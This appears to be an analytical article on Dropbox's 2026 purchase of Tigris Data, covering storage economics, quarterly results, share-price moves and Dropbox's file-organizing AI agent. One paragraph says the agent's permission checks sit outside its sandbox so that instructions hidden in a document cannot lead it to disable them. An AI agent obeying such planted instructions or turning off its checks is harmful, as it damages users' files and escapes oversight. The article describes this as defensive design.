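Audio needs a transcript first. An hour of speech contains around 9,000 words, so a recording of nearly 60 megabytes becomes a text file of about 50 kilobytes. The software usually saves each sentence's start time so that an answer can point to the right moment in the recording.

Video combines a soundtrack with thousands of pictures. At one frame per second, an hour of video gives 3,600 frames, and their embeddings take up about 14 megabytes, compared with 4.5 gigabytes for a typical video file. Many of the frames are nearly identical, so the software can reduce the work by keeping only one or two from each shot, but it can then miss a product label or a warning light that appears only briefly.

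Dropbox already has some relevant technology from Mobius Labs, which it bought in 2025. Appu Shaji, a co-founder of Mobius Labs, expected its models to support agents that analyze multimedia and act on it (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Dropbox could offer the same models to developers, but it hasn't linked them to its Agent Cloud plans in either announcement.

When files are processed where they are stored, a new object can start the job automatically, and the storage service can remove old embeddings when someone replaces or deletes the file. This also saves Tigris money. Tigris charges no egress fee, so it bears the cost when a customer sends 100 terabytes of video to another company for processing. If Tigris processed the video itself, it would avoid much of that traffic and could charge for the work.

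However, software can't meaningfully compare embeddings from different models, so a customer that switches to a better model has to process the whole collection again. Customers will therefore want a choice of models, or at least a way to export the results. Dropbox will also need GPUs close to the data, some of which Tigris stores in Europe.

### What Tigris promised its customers

Tariq told developers that they would keep the same product, S3-compatible interface, prices, staff and support contacts. To hosting companies and GPU suppliers, which use Tigris or recommend it to their own customers, he wrote that Tigris was a storage layer and would "remain one." It would continue to work with whichever computing provider a developer chose.

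The promise about computing matters because Railway or Fly.io would have good reason to leave if Tigris began to compete with them. Dropbox is a fairly safe owner because it doesn't rent out servers or GPUs, whereas a GPU cloud that bought Tigris would have been tempted to favor its own chips. Content processing would make the distinction a little less clear, since transcribing a video is computing, but it would probably bother a hosting company less than a business that sells transcription.

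Dropbox also has an interest in keeping the S3-compatible interface, because a change would break customers' programs and make it easier for them to leave. Prices are less certain. Free egress becomes more expensive to provide as customers move more data, and the cost of disks may keep rising. Tariq set no period during which prices would stay the same. When Dropbox announced that the purchase was complete, it again promised flexibility in where customers build and run their applications but didn't mention prices. Customers with long contracts are better protected than those who pay month to month at the list price.

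Keeping the promise of the same team depends on the employees as much as on Dropbox. Kelly quoted Tariq as saying that Dropbox's experience would help Tigris support larger workloads while it kept up its "direct technical collaboration" with customers. That collaboration is easier with a few large customers than with the much bigger customer base Dropbox presumably wants.

### The AI agent for Dropbox's own users

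The other product Dropbox launched on November 5 is for people who already keep files in Dropbox. Dropbox's *From storage to action* describes an agent that can sort folders, rename and convert files, edit PDFs and transcribe recordings. The user describes the result they want, the agent proposes a plan, and the agent changes the files once the user approves. Users can switch between supported AI models in the same session without separate accounts with the companies that make them.

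One customer had the agent sort 1,200 badly named images into folders, which took about 10 minutes. Another said it reorganized about 100 files in two or three minutes, a job that took him 15 to 20 minutes by hand. Dropbox chose these examples, and neither task was very complicated, but the time saved on tedious work is believable.

Dropbox made the agent by combining Horn's sandbox, which now runs on Dropbox's servers, with an interface and permission controls from another engineer, Rich Chan. Chan used a coding agent to turn pictures of receipts into expense reports each week, and was tired of copying the receipts out of Dropbox first. In a week, he built an interface inside the Dropbox desktop app that let him choose which files the agent could use and trace each change to the conversation that caused it.

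The agent works inside the sandbox, but the permission checks run outside it, so the agent can't simply turn them off if it misunderstands a request or is misled by instructions hidden in a document. It can still damage files it has permission to change, which is why the version history matters. Dropbox records what the agent did and lets users undo supported changes, which implies that some changes can't be undone.

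By the day of the announcement, more than 70,000 teams had the new features, up from a select group of testers in August. Even if those teams averaged ten people each, they would make up less than 4% of Dropbox's paying users, and some may not use the features. The first release was in English only, for eligible teams on the Standard and Advanced business plans in the United States, Britain and Australia. Dropbox planned a wider release in 2027.

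This product and DBX Agent Cloud have different buyers. An advertising agency might use Dropbox's agent to sort its campaign files, while a company training a video model might use Agent Cloud for its storage buckets. The agent had also reached those 70,000 teams before Dropbox owned Tigris, so it presumably didn't depend on Tigris's storage.

The two have more in common technically. To build its agent, Dropbox needed to make online files work with ordinary software, limit what the agent could change and reverse its mistakes. Other companies building agents have the same needs. Tigris's snapshots and forks already help reverse mistakes, and the planned filesystem would help online files work with ordinary software. Dropbox's experience with permissions could also help limit what agents change, but the company hasn't announced plans to sell its permissions technology to developers.

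## Investors, customers and the arguments over the purchase

Dropbox announced the purchase shortly before the stock market opened on November 5, giving investors a full trading day to consider it before seeing the company's third-quarter results. Dropbox published those results after the market closed and then held a call with analysts.

### A profitable quarter with little growth

Revenue was $637.3 million, 0.5% more than a year earlier. The table shows the year so far, from Dropbox's *News releases*.

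| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $629.5 million | $631.5 million | $637.3 million |
| Change on the year | +0.8% | +0.9% | +0.5% |
| Change excluding FormSwift | +2.0% | +1.7% | +1.0% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 40.1% | 39.7% | 42.2% |
| Cash from operations | $204.5 million | $238.5 million | $259.2 million |

Dropbox was becoming more profitable, but its growth was slowing. Even excluding FormSwift, which it was closing, its growth rate halved between the first quarter and the third.

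Adjusted profit was 88 cents a share, above the 73 cents analysts expected and 19% more than a year earlier. Buybacks account for nearly all of the year-over-year increase. Dropbox had an average of 265.1 million shares in the third quarter of 2025, counting those it might have to issue, and its market value implies about 226 million in November 2026. If total profit had stayed the same, the drop in shares would have raised profit per share from 74 cents to about 87.

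Kearing (2026) summarized the earnings call in *Dropbox (NASDAQ:DBX) Posts Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Estimates By $0.15 EPS*, reporting that Dropbox had added about 60,000 paying users, excluding FormSwift, in its fourth consecutive quarter of growth. At the average of $140 a year each, these users would bring in $8.4 million a year. The actual amount is probably lower because many new users choose the cheaper Simple plan.

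Nearly 90% of the users who received Dropbox's new AI features preferred the new version, and more than 20% of eligible teams had used the AI credits included in their plans. Dropbox intended to sell extra credits but had only begun to earn money from them.

A week before the results, Dropbox also announced about 200 job cuts, or 9% of its workforce, according to *Dropbox to cut 9% of workforce as CTO Ali Dasdan exits* (Mullick, 2026). Dasdan, the chief technology officer and Dropbox's most senior engineer, was due to leave on November 18, at about the time the company took over Tigris, its largest purchase and one of its most technical.

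On the call, management raised its forecast for 2026. It now expected revenue of about $2.53 billion, an adjusted operating margin of about 40.5% and at least $1.075 billion in unlevered free cash flow. For 2027 it expected roughly flat revenue, not counting Tigris, because the end of FormSwift would reduce revenue, exchange rates would help less, and new products would take time to sell. It also expected the operating margin to rise by about 1.5 percentage points, which is worth about $38 million a year at Dropbox's level of revenue.

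Management gave no detailed financial expectations for Tigris. Its revenue, costs and profit margin are unknown, as is the number of customers who pay more than a token amount. Dropbox's 2027 outlook, which excludes Tigris, shows that the company expected no growth from the rest of its business. Companies often leave pending purchases out of their forecasts, so the exclusion doesn't show that Dropbox considered Tigris's revenue too small to matter.

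### What the share price can show

Dropbox's shares fell about 5% between November 5 and November 20. The prices below come from FinancialContent, Kearing, EconoTimes and *DBX*, Earnings Feed's page on the company's filings and share price.

| Time | Share price | Latest news |
|---|---|---|
| November 5, close | $35.76 | Tigris purchase, announced that morning |
| November 5, after the close | $36.62 | Third-quarter results |
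| November 6 | $34.66 | The call, including the 2027 outlook |
| November 9, close | $32.58 | Plan to sell $1 billion of convertible notes |
| November 20, close | $33.91 | None of similar importance |

The shares rose 2.4% on the evening of November 5, before the call. This was probably a response to the results, because investors had known about Tigris all day. The next day the shares closed 3.1% below their previous close, with trading volume about 60% higher than usual. The call was the main news in between, so the flat outlook for 2027 most likely caused the fall, although management also discussed Tigris.

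The fall on Monday, November 9, was larger, at 6%. Dropbox announced a sale of convertible notes that day and later raised the amount to $1.1 billion. Investors who buy such notes often borrow and sell the issuing company's shares to protect themselves against a drop in the share price, which can push the price down as soon as the company announces the sale. The notes may also become new shares if Dropbox's share price rises above about $40.73, which would reduce existing shareholders' stakes in the company.

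These price changes include any movement in the wider market, so they can't isolate what investors thought of Tigris. The purchase price equaled 4.5% of Dropbox's market value. If investors had thought Tigris worthless, the shares would have needed to fall by only about that much to reflect it, which is less than they moved on November 9 alone.

Earnings Feed noted that seven Dropbox insiders sold $4.2 million of shares on November 17 and 18. The sales are weak evidence of pessimism, because executives often sell shares soon after receiving them as pay, and seven people selling within two days suggests they received their shares on the same date.

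Analysts' published ratings reveal even less about the deal, because all the dated ones in Kearing's summary came before the announcement:

| Firm | Date | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | August 7 | Kept at "underperform" |
| William Blair | August 7 | Raised from "underperform" to "market perform" |
| Citigroup | September 24 | Cut from "neutral" to "sell", with a target price of $29 |
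| Stephens | November 3 | Started at "equal weight", with a target price of $39 |
| Weiss Ratings | November 3 | Raised from "hold" to "buy" |

Stephens and Weiss issued their ratings on the day Dropbox signed the agreement, two days before it became public. Opinions of Dropbox were divided, but the disagreement was about its existing business.

### Dropbox's case for the purchase

The French technology site Begeek called the purchase a real shift in *Dropbox investit gros pour devenir le coffre-fort des agents IA* (2026). Dropbox's management put more emphasis on continuity. Alkarmi wanted Dropbox to become the "trusted, independent content foundation for the AI era," and presented Agent Cloud as a new use for infrastructure the company already had.

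He argues that AI companies need more object storage and that Tigris already has developers as customers. Dropbox has infrastructure and a sales force, and management believes the combination can grow faster than Tigris could alone. The demand is real, as the shortage of disks suggests, but many suppliers are trying to meet it, so Dropbox isn't guaranteed a profit.

The second part of the case is Dropbox's experience, and Kelly quoted Tariq on the company's nearly two decades of running storage at scale. Dropbox knows how to buy disks in bulk, plan for their failure and move very large amounts of data without losing any. Much of that is useful to Tigris, but Magic Pocket serves programs that Dropbox's own engineers write and can change if they strain the system. The engineers won't have that option when a customer's thousand machines all start reading the same bucket.

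Dropbox also has the money to build ahead of demand. If Tigris won a customer with 50 petabytes, the disks alone would cost $3 million, assuming, as earlier, three petabytes of disk per petabyte of data and $20 per terabyte. Dropbox generates more than that in cash every two days. Servers, network equipment and space would add to the cost, and Tigris would have to pay for much of it before the customer's first bill. As a startup that had recently raised $25 million, Tigris would have had difficulty financing a few such customers at once.

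Dropbox's ownership can also help Tigris sell to large companies. A company that wants to store its only copy of a valuable dataset has to consider whether a young supplier will still exist in five years, and a rich owner makes Tigris a safer choice in that respect. Dropbox already has people who negotiate contracts with large businesses.

Finally, Dropbox has an advantage over Amazon and the GPU clouds because it has no computing business of its own to favor. In its completion notice, Dropbox promised AI companies a consistent home for their data as their models and computing needs changed. The purchase preserved this advantage, which Tigris already had.

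### What Tigris would have to earn

If Dropbox wants, for illustration, a 10% yearly return on its $350 million, Tigris would need to earn $35 million a year. If Tigris kept 20 cents of every dollar of revenue as operating profit, it would have to grow to $175 million in yearly revenue.

At the current list price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, each gigabyte brings in 24 cents a year, so Tigris would have to store about 730 petabytes to bring in $175 million a year. With a 40% margin, it would need half as much revenue, $87.5 million, and about 365 petabytes.

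Large customers usually negotiate discounts, and Tigris also sells cheaper tiers for rarely used data. The table shows how much customers would have to store at lower average prices.

| Average price per gigabyte a month | Data needed at a 20% margin | Data needed at a 40% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cents (current list price) | 730 petabytes | 365 petabytes |
| 1.5 cents | 970 petabytes | 485 petabytes |
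| 1 cent | 1,460 petabytes | 730 petabytes |

A 40% margin is much less likely at the lower prices, because a petabyte costs Tigris about the same to store whatever the customer pays. At list price and a 20% margin, Tigris would need to store about 585 petabytes instead of 730 if request fees made up a fifth of revenue.

These are large amounts. Dropbox held a little over 600 petabytes in 2016, nine years after it was founded. Fal had just over 100 terabytes on Tigris in May 2024, and it would take about 7,300 customers of that size to reach 730 petabytes. But the largest AI training workloads use hundreds of petabytes each, so two or three very big customers could be enough. Those customers would also have the most power to demand a discount.

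Under the earlier assumptions, storing 730 petabytes would take nearly 2,200 petabytes of disk, or around 68,000 of Dropbox's largest drives. The drives would cost about $44 million, not including servers. Dropbox would need to earn a return on this equipment as well as on the purchase price.

Tax and delay raise the target further. US federal tax takes 21% of profit, so $35 million after tax requires about $44 million before it, or roughly $222 million in revenue at a 20% margin. If Tigris makes no profit for three years, it must then earn about $47 million a year, ignoring tax, to give Dropbox the same return.

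In November, Dropbox was worth about four times its yearly revenue, counting its debt and subtracting its cash. At the same ratio, a price of $350 million would imply that Tigris had $87.5 million in yearly revenue. At list price, that revenue would mean storing 365 petabytes of data on about $22 million of disks, compared with the $31.9 million that Tigris is known to have raised. Tigris is probably still far from these figures, so Dropbox most likely paid a much higher multiple for Tigris than investors were paying for Dropbox, because it expects Tigris to grow quickly.

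### Buying back shares instead

Dropbox could have spent the money on its own shares instead. In June 2026 it announced a program to buy back up to $900 million of them. At the share price on November 6, $350 million would have bought about 4.5% of the company.

Dropbox was generating about $720 million in cash a year after payments on leased hardware. Retiring 4.5% of its shares would have given the remaining shareholders a claim on another $32 million of that each year. This return of about 9% is close to the 10% used above, and it would have started immediately and required no new customers.

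The comparison favors buybacks only as long as the file-sharing business holds up. If its cash flow shrank by 5% a year, the extra $32 million would fall to about $25 million after five years. Buybacks also make shareholders more dependent on that business, while Tigris gives them some protection if people stop paying for file sharing. Dropbox had already spent $697 million on buybacks in the first half of the year and could afford both, so it was reasonable to try something else with part of its cash. The purchase still has to do better than buybacks, which are a fairly good alternative.

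### Can competitors undercut Tigris?

Cloudflare, Backblaze and Wasabi already offer cheaper storage. Amazon and Google could also lower their prices or egress fees and pay for the cuts with profits from other services.

A price cut would sharply reduce Tigris's profit. In the example with $175 million in revenue and a 20% margin, costs are $140 million. If Tigris had to match Cloudflare's 2025 price of 1.5 cents, its revenue would fall to about $131 million and it would lose $9 million a year. In the example with a 40% margin, the same price cut would reduce profit from $35 million to $13 million.

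Tigris's best defense against rivals is that they would have to match its features as well as its price. Fal and Railway chose Tigris even though cheaper services existed, and in Prisma's test it handled small files much faster than Cloudflare's store. Its forks can also save customers from paying for many copies of the same data.

Amazon has its own reason to avoid a general price cut, because it would lose revenue on the data its customers already store. A private discount for one large customer would cost Amazon much less and be much harder for Tigris to anticipate. Tigris is therefore most at risk of losing the very large accounts that would bring it to 730 petabytes fastest. Customers with many small files, spread over several clouds, are easier to keep.

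### Selling to a different buyer

Dropbox mostly sells to office workers, small businesses and the managers who buy software for them. Engineers choosing object storage read the documentation, run a test like Prisma's, and may move an application over before anyone talks to a salesperson, so Dropbox's sales staff may help Tigris less than management hopes.

The research firm StockStory, in an article republished by FinancialContent, also questioned how efficiently Dropbox wins customers in its existing market. It estimated that Dropbox needed 89 months, or more than seven years, to earn back what it spends to win a new customer, and took this as a sign of strong competition. Analysts usually calculate such figures by comparing sales and marketing costs with revenue growth, so the figures look terrible for any company that isn't growing, even if much of the spending goes toward keeping existing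 customers. The 89-month estimate probably exaggerates the problem, but Tigris clearly can't rely on Dropbox for a cheap way to find new customers.

Hosting companies such as Railway sell Tigris's storage to their users, and developers can start with 5 free gigabytes. In the past two years, Dropbox has also gained experience with pricing, sign-up and payment, which matter for any service that people buy online. It would make sense for Tigris's engineers to keep attracting developers while Dropbox's staff handle long contracts, security reviews and large accounts.

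That depends on Tigris's engineers staying and having time for customers. Large customers often want special features, and a small team that builds them has less time to help other customers.

### Lower margins

Storage for developers may well be less profitable than file sharing. Many Dropbox subscribers use only part of the space they pay for, and they pay for the software as well as the disks. A Tigris customer pays for the amount of data stored, can read that data repeatedly without an egress fee, and can easily compare the price with a competitor's.

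Adding $175 million of revenue at a 20% margin to Dropbox's 2026 forecast would raise its operating profit from about $1.02 billion to $1.06 billion, but lower its overall margin modestly, from 40.5% to 39.2%. The decline would cancel most of the improvement management expected in 2027.

A lower margin isn't a problem in itself, because Dropbox would still earn $35 million more. The purchase could also bring back some growth. If Tigris took five years to reach $175 million in revenue, it would add about 1.4 percentage points a year to Dropbox's growth, which the company expects to be zero in 2027. But investors have come to value Dropbox for its high margins and steady cash, and some may prefer that it pay them the money instead.

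Tigris's margin could also improve. Tigris Data says its storage is built on its own hardware, so it doesn't pay another cloud company's markup in the regions where it uses that hardware. Dropbox may be able to buy the hardware for less and pack it more tightly. Much of the engineering cost also stays the same whether customers store 10 petabytes or 300. A 40% margin is therefore possible at a large scale, but Tigris could easily lose money for the first few years if it grows fast.

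### The record of earlier purchases

Dropbox's revenue grew by an average of only 3.9% a year over the five years to late 2026 and stopped growing in the last two, even though the company had bought DocSend shortly before that period and FormSwift during it. In February, S&P Global (2026) reported that FormSwift had dragged down revenue in the last quarter of 2025 and that Dropbox would close it to concentrate on expanding Dash. By August, Dropbox had changed its plans for Dash too and was building Dash's features into its main product.

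Dropbox has had three main hopes for growth in a single year: Dash, AI inside Dropbox, and storage for AI companies. This is a good reason to doubt that it can predict which businesses will grow. Changing course can show good judgment, and folding Dash into Dropbox seems to have been sensible, but AI companies that trust Tigris with their data will want an owner that stays committed to the business for more than nine months.

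Tigris has advantages that Dropbox's earlier purchases lacked. Demand for its product is growing regardless of what Dropbox does, and customers were already using it for demanding work. AI models made the templates FormSwift sold easy to produce, but they also create more files for Tigris to store. Tigris is also separate enough from Dropbox's other products that Dropbox could leave it alone and still benefit.

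Dropbox would lose much of the benefit of buying Tigris if it left the company alone. Cheaper disks, more regions, a filesystem and content processing require engineers from both companies to work together, just after Dropbox cut 9% of its staff and lost its technology chief. Dropbox may have planned its cuts to leave room for Agent Cloud, but it hasn't published how many engineers it will assign to the work.

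### How customers and partners responded

Most public statements about continuity have come from Dropbox and Tigris, which both had reason to reassure customers. Little is known about how customers reacted. Fly.io, Railway and fal, the companies whose views would matter most, are not known to have commented publicly on the purchase.

Fly.io and Railway have some reasons to welcome the purchase. They depend on Tigris for part of what they sell, and a wealthy owner makes it less likely that Tigris will run out of money or disks. The same dependence gives them reasons to worry. The 2025 funding round already worried some Fly.io customers, and a change of owner is a much bigger event. Fly.io's partnership also covers regions such as Sydney and Johannesburg, which may bring in too little revenue to interest Dropbox.

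Customers who dislike the new owner can leave fairly cheaply. Copying out 100 terabytes of 1-megabyte objects costs about $50 in request fees, compared with about $8,000 in egress fees at Amazon. A simple application needs few changes, but customers who use forks and snapshots would find it harder to leave because they would have to rebuild part of their systems.

Customers' freedom to leave protects them better than a general promise about prices does. If Dropbox raised prices sharply or let the service decline, many of them could leave within weeks. Dropbox paid $350 million for a business whose customers face few practical obstacles to leaving, so it has to keep the service good enough that they want to stay.

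Little has visibly changed since the deal closed. In its completion notice, Dropbox announced no new regions or prices, and no dates for the filesystem or content processing. A few weeks is too short for the purchase to have had much effect, especially since moving data onto Dropbox's machines or opening a new region would probably take months.
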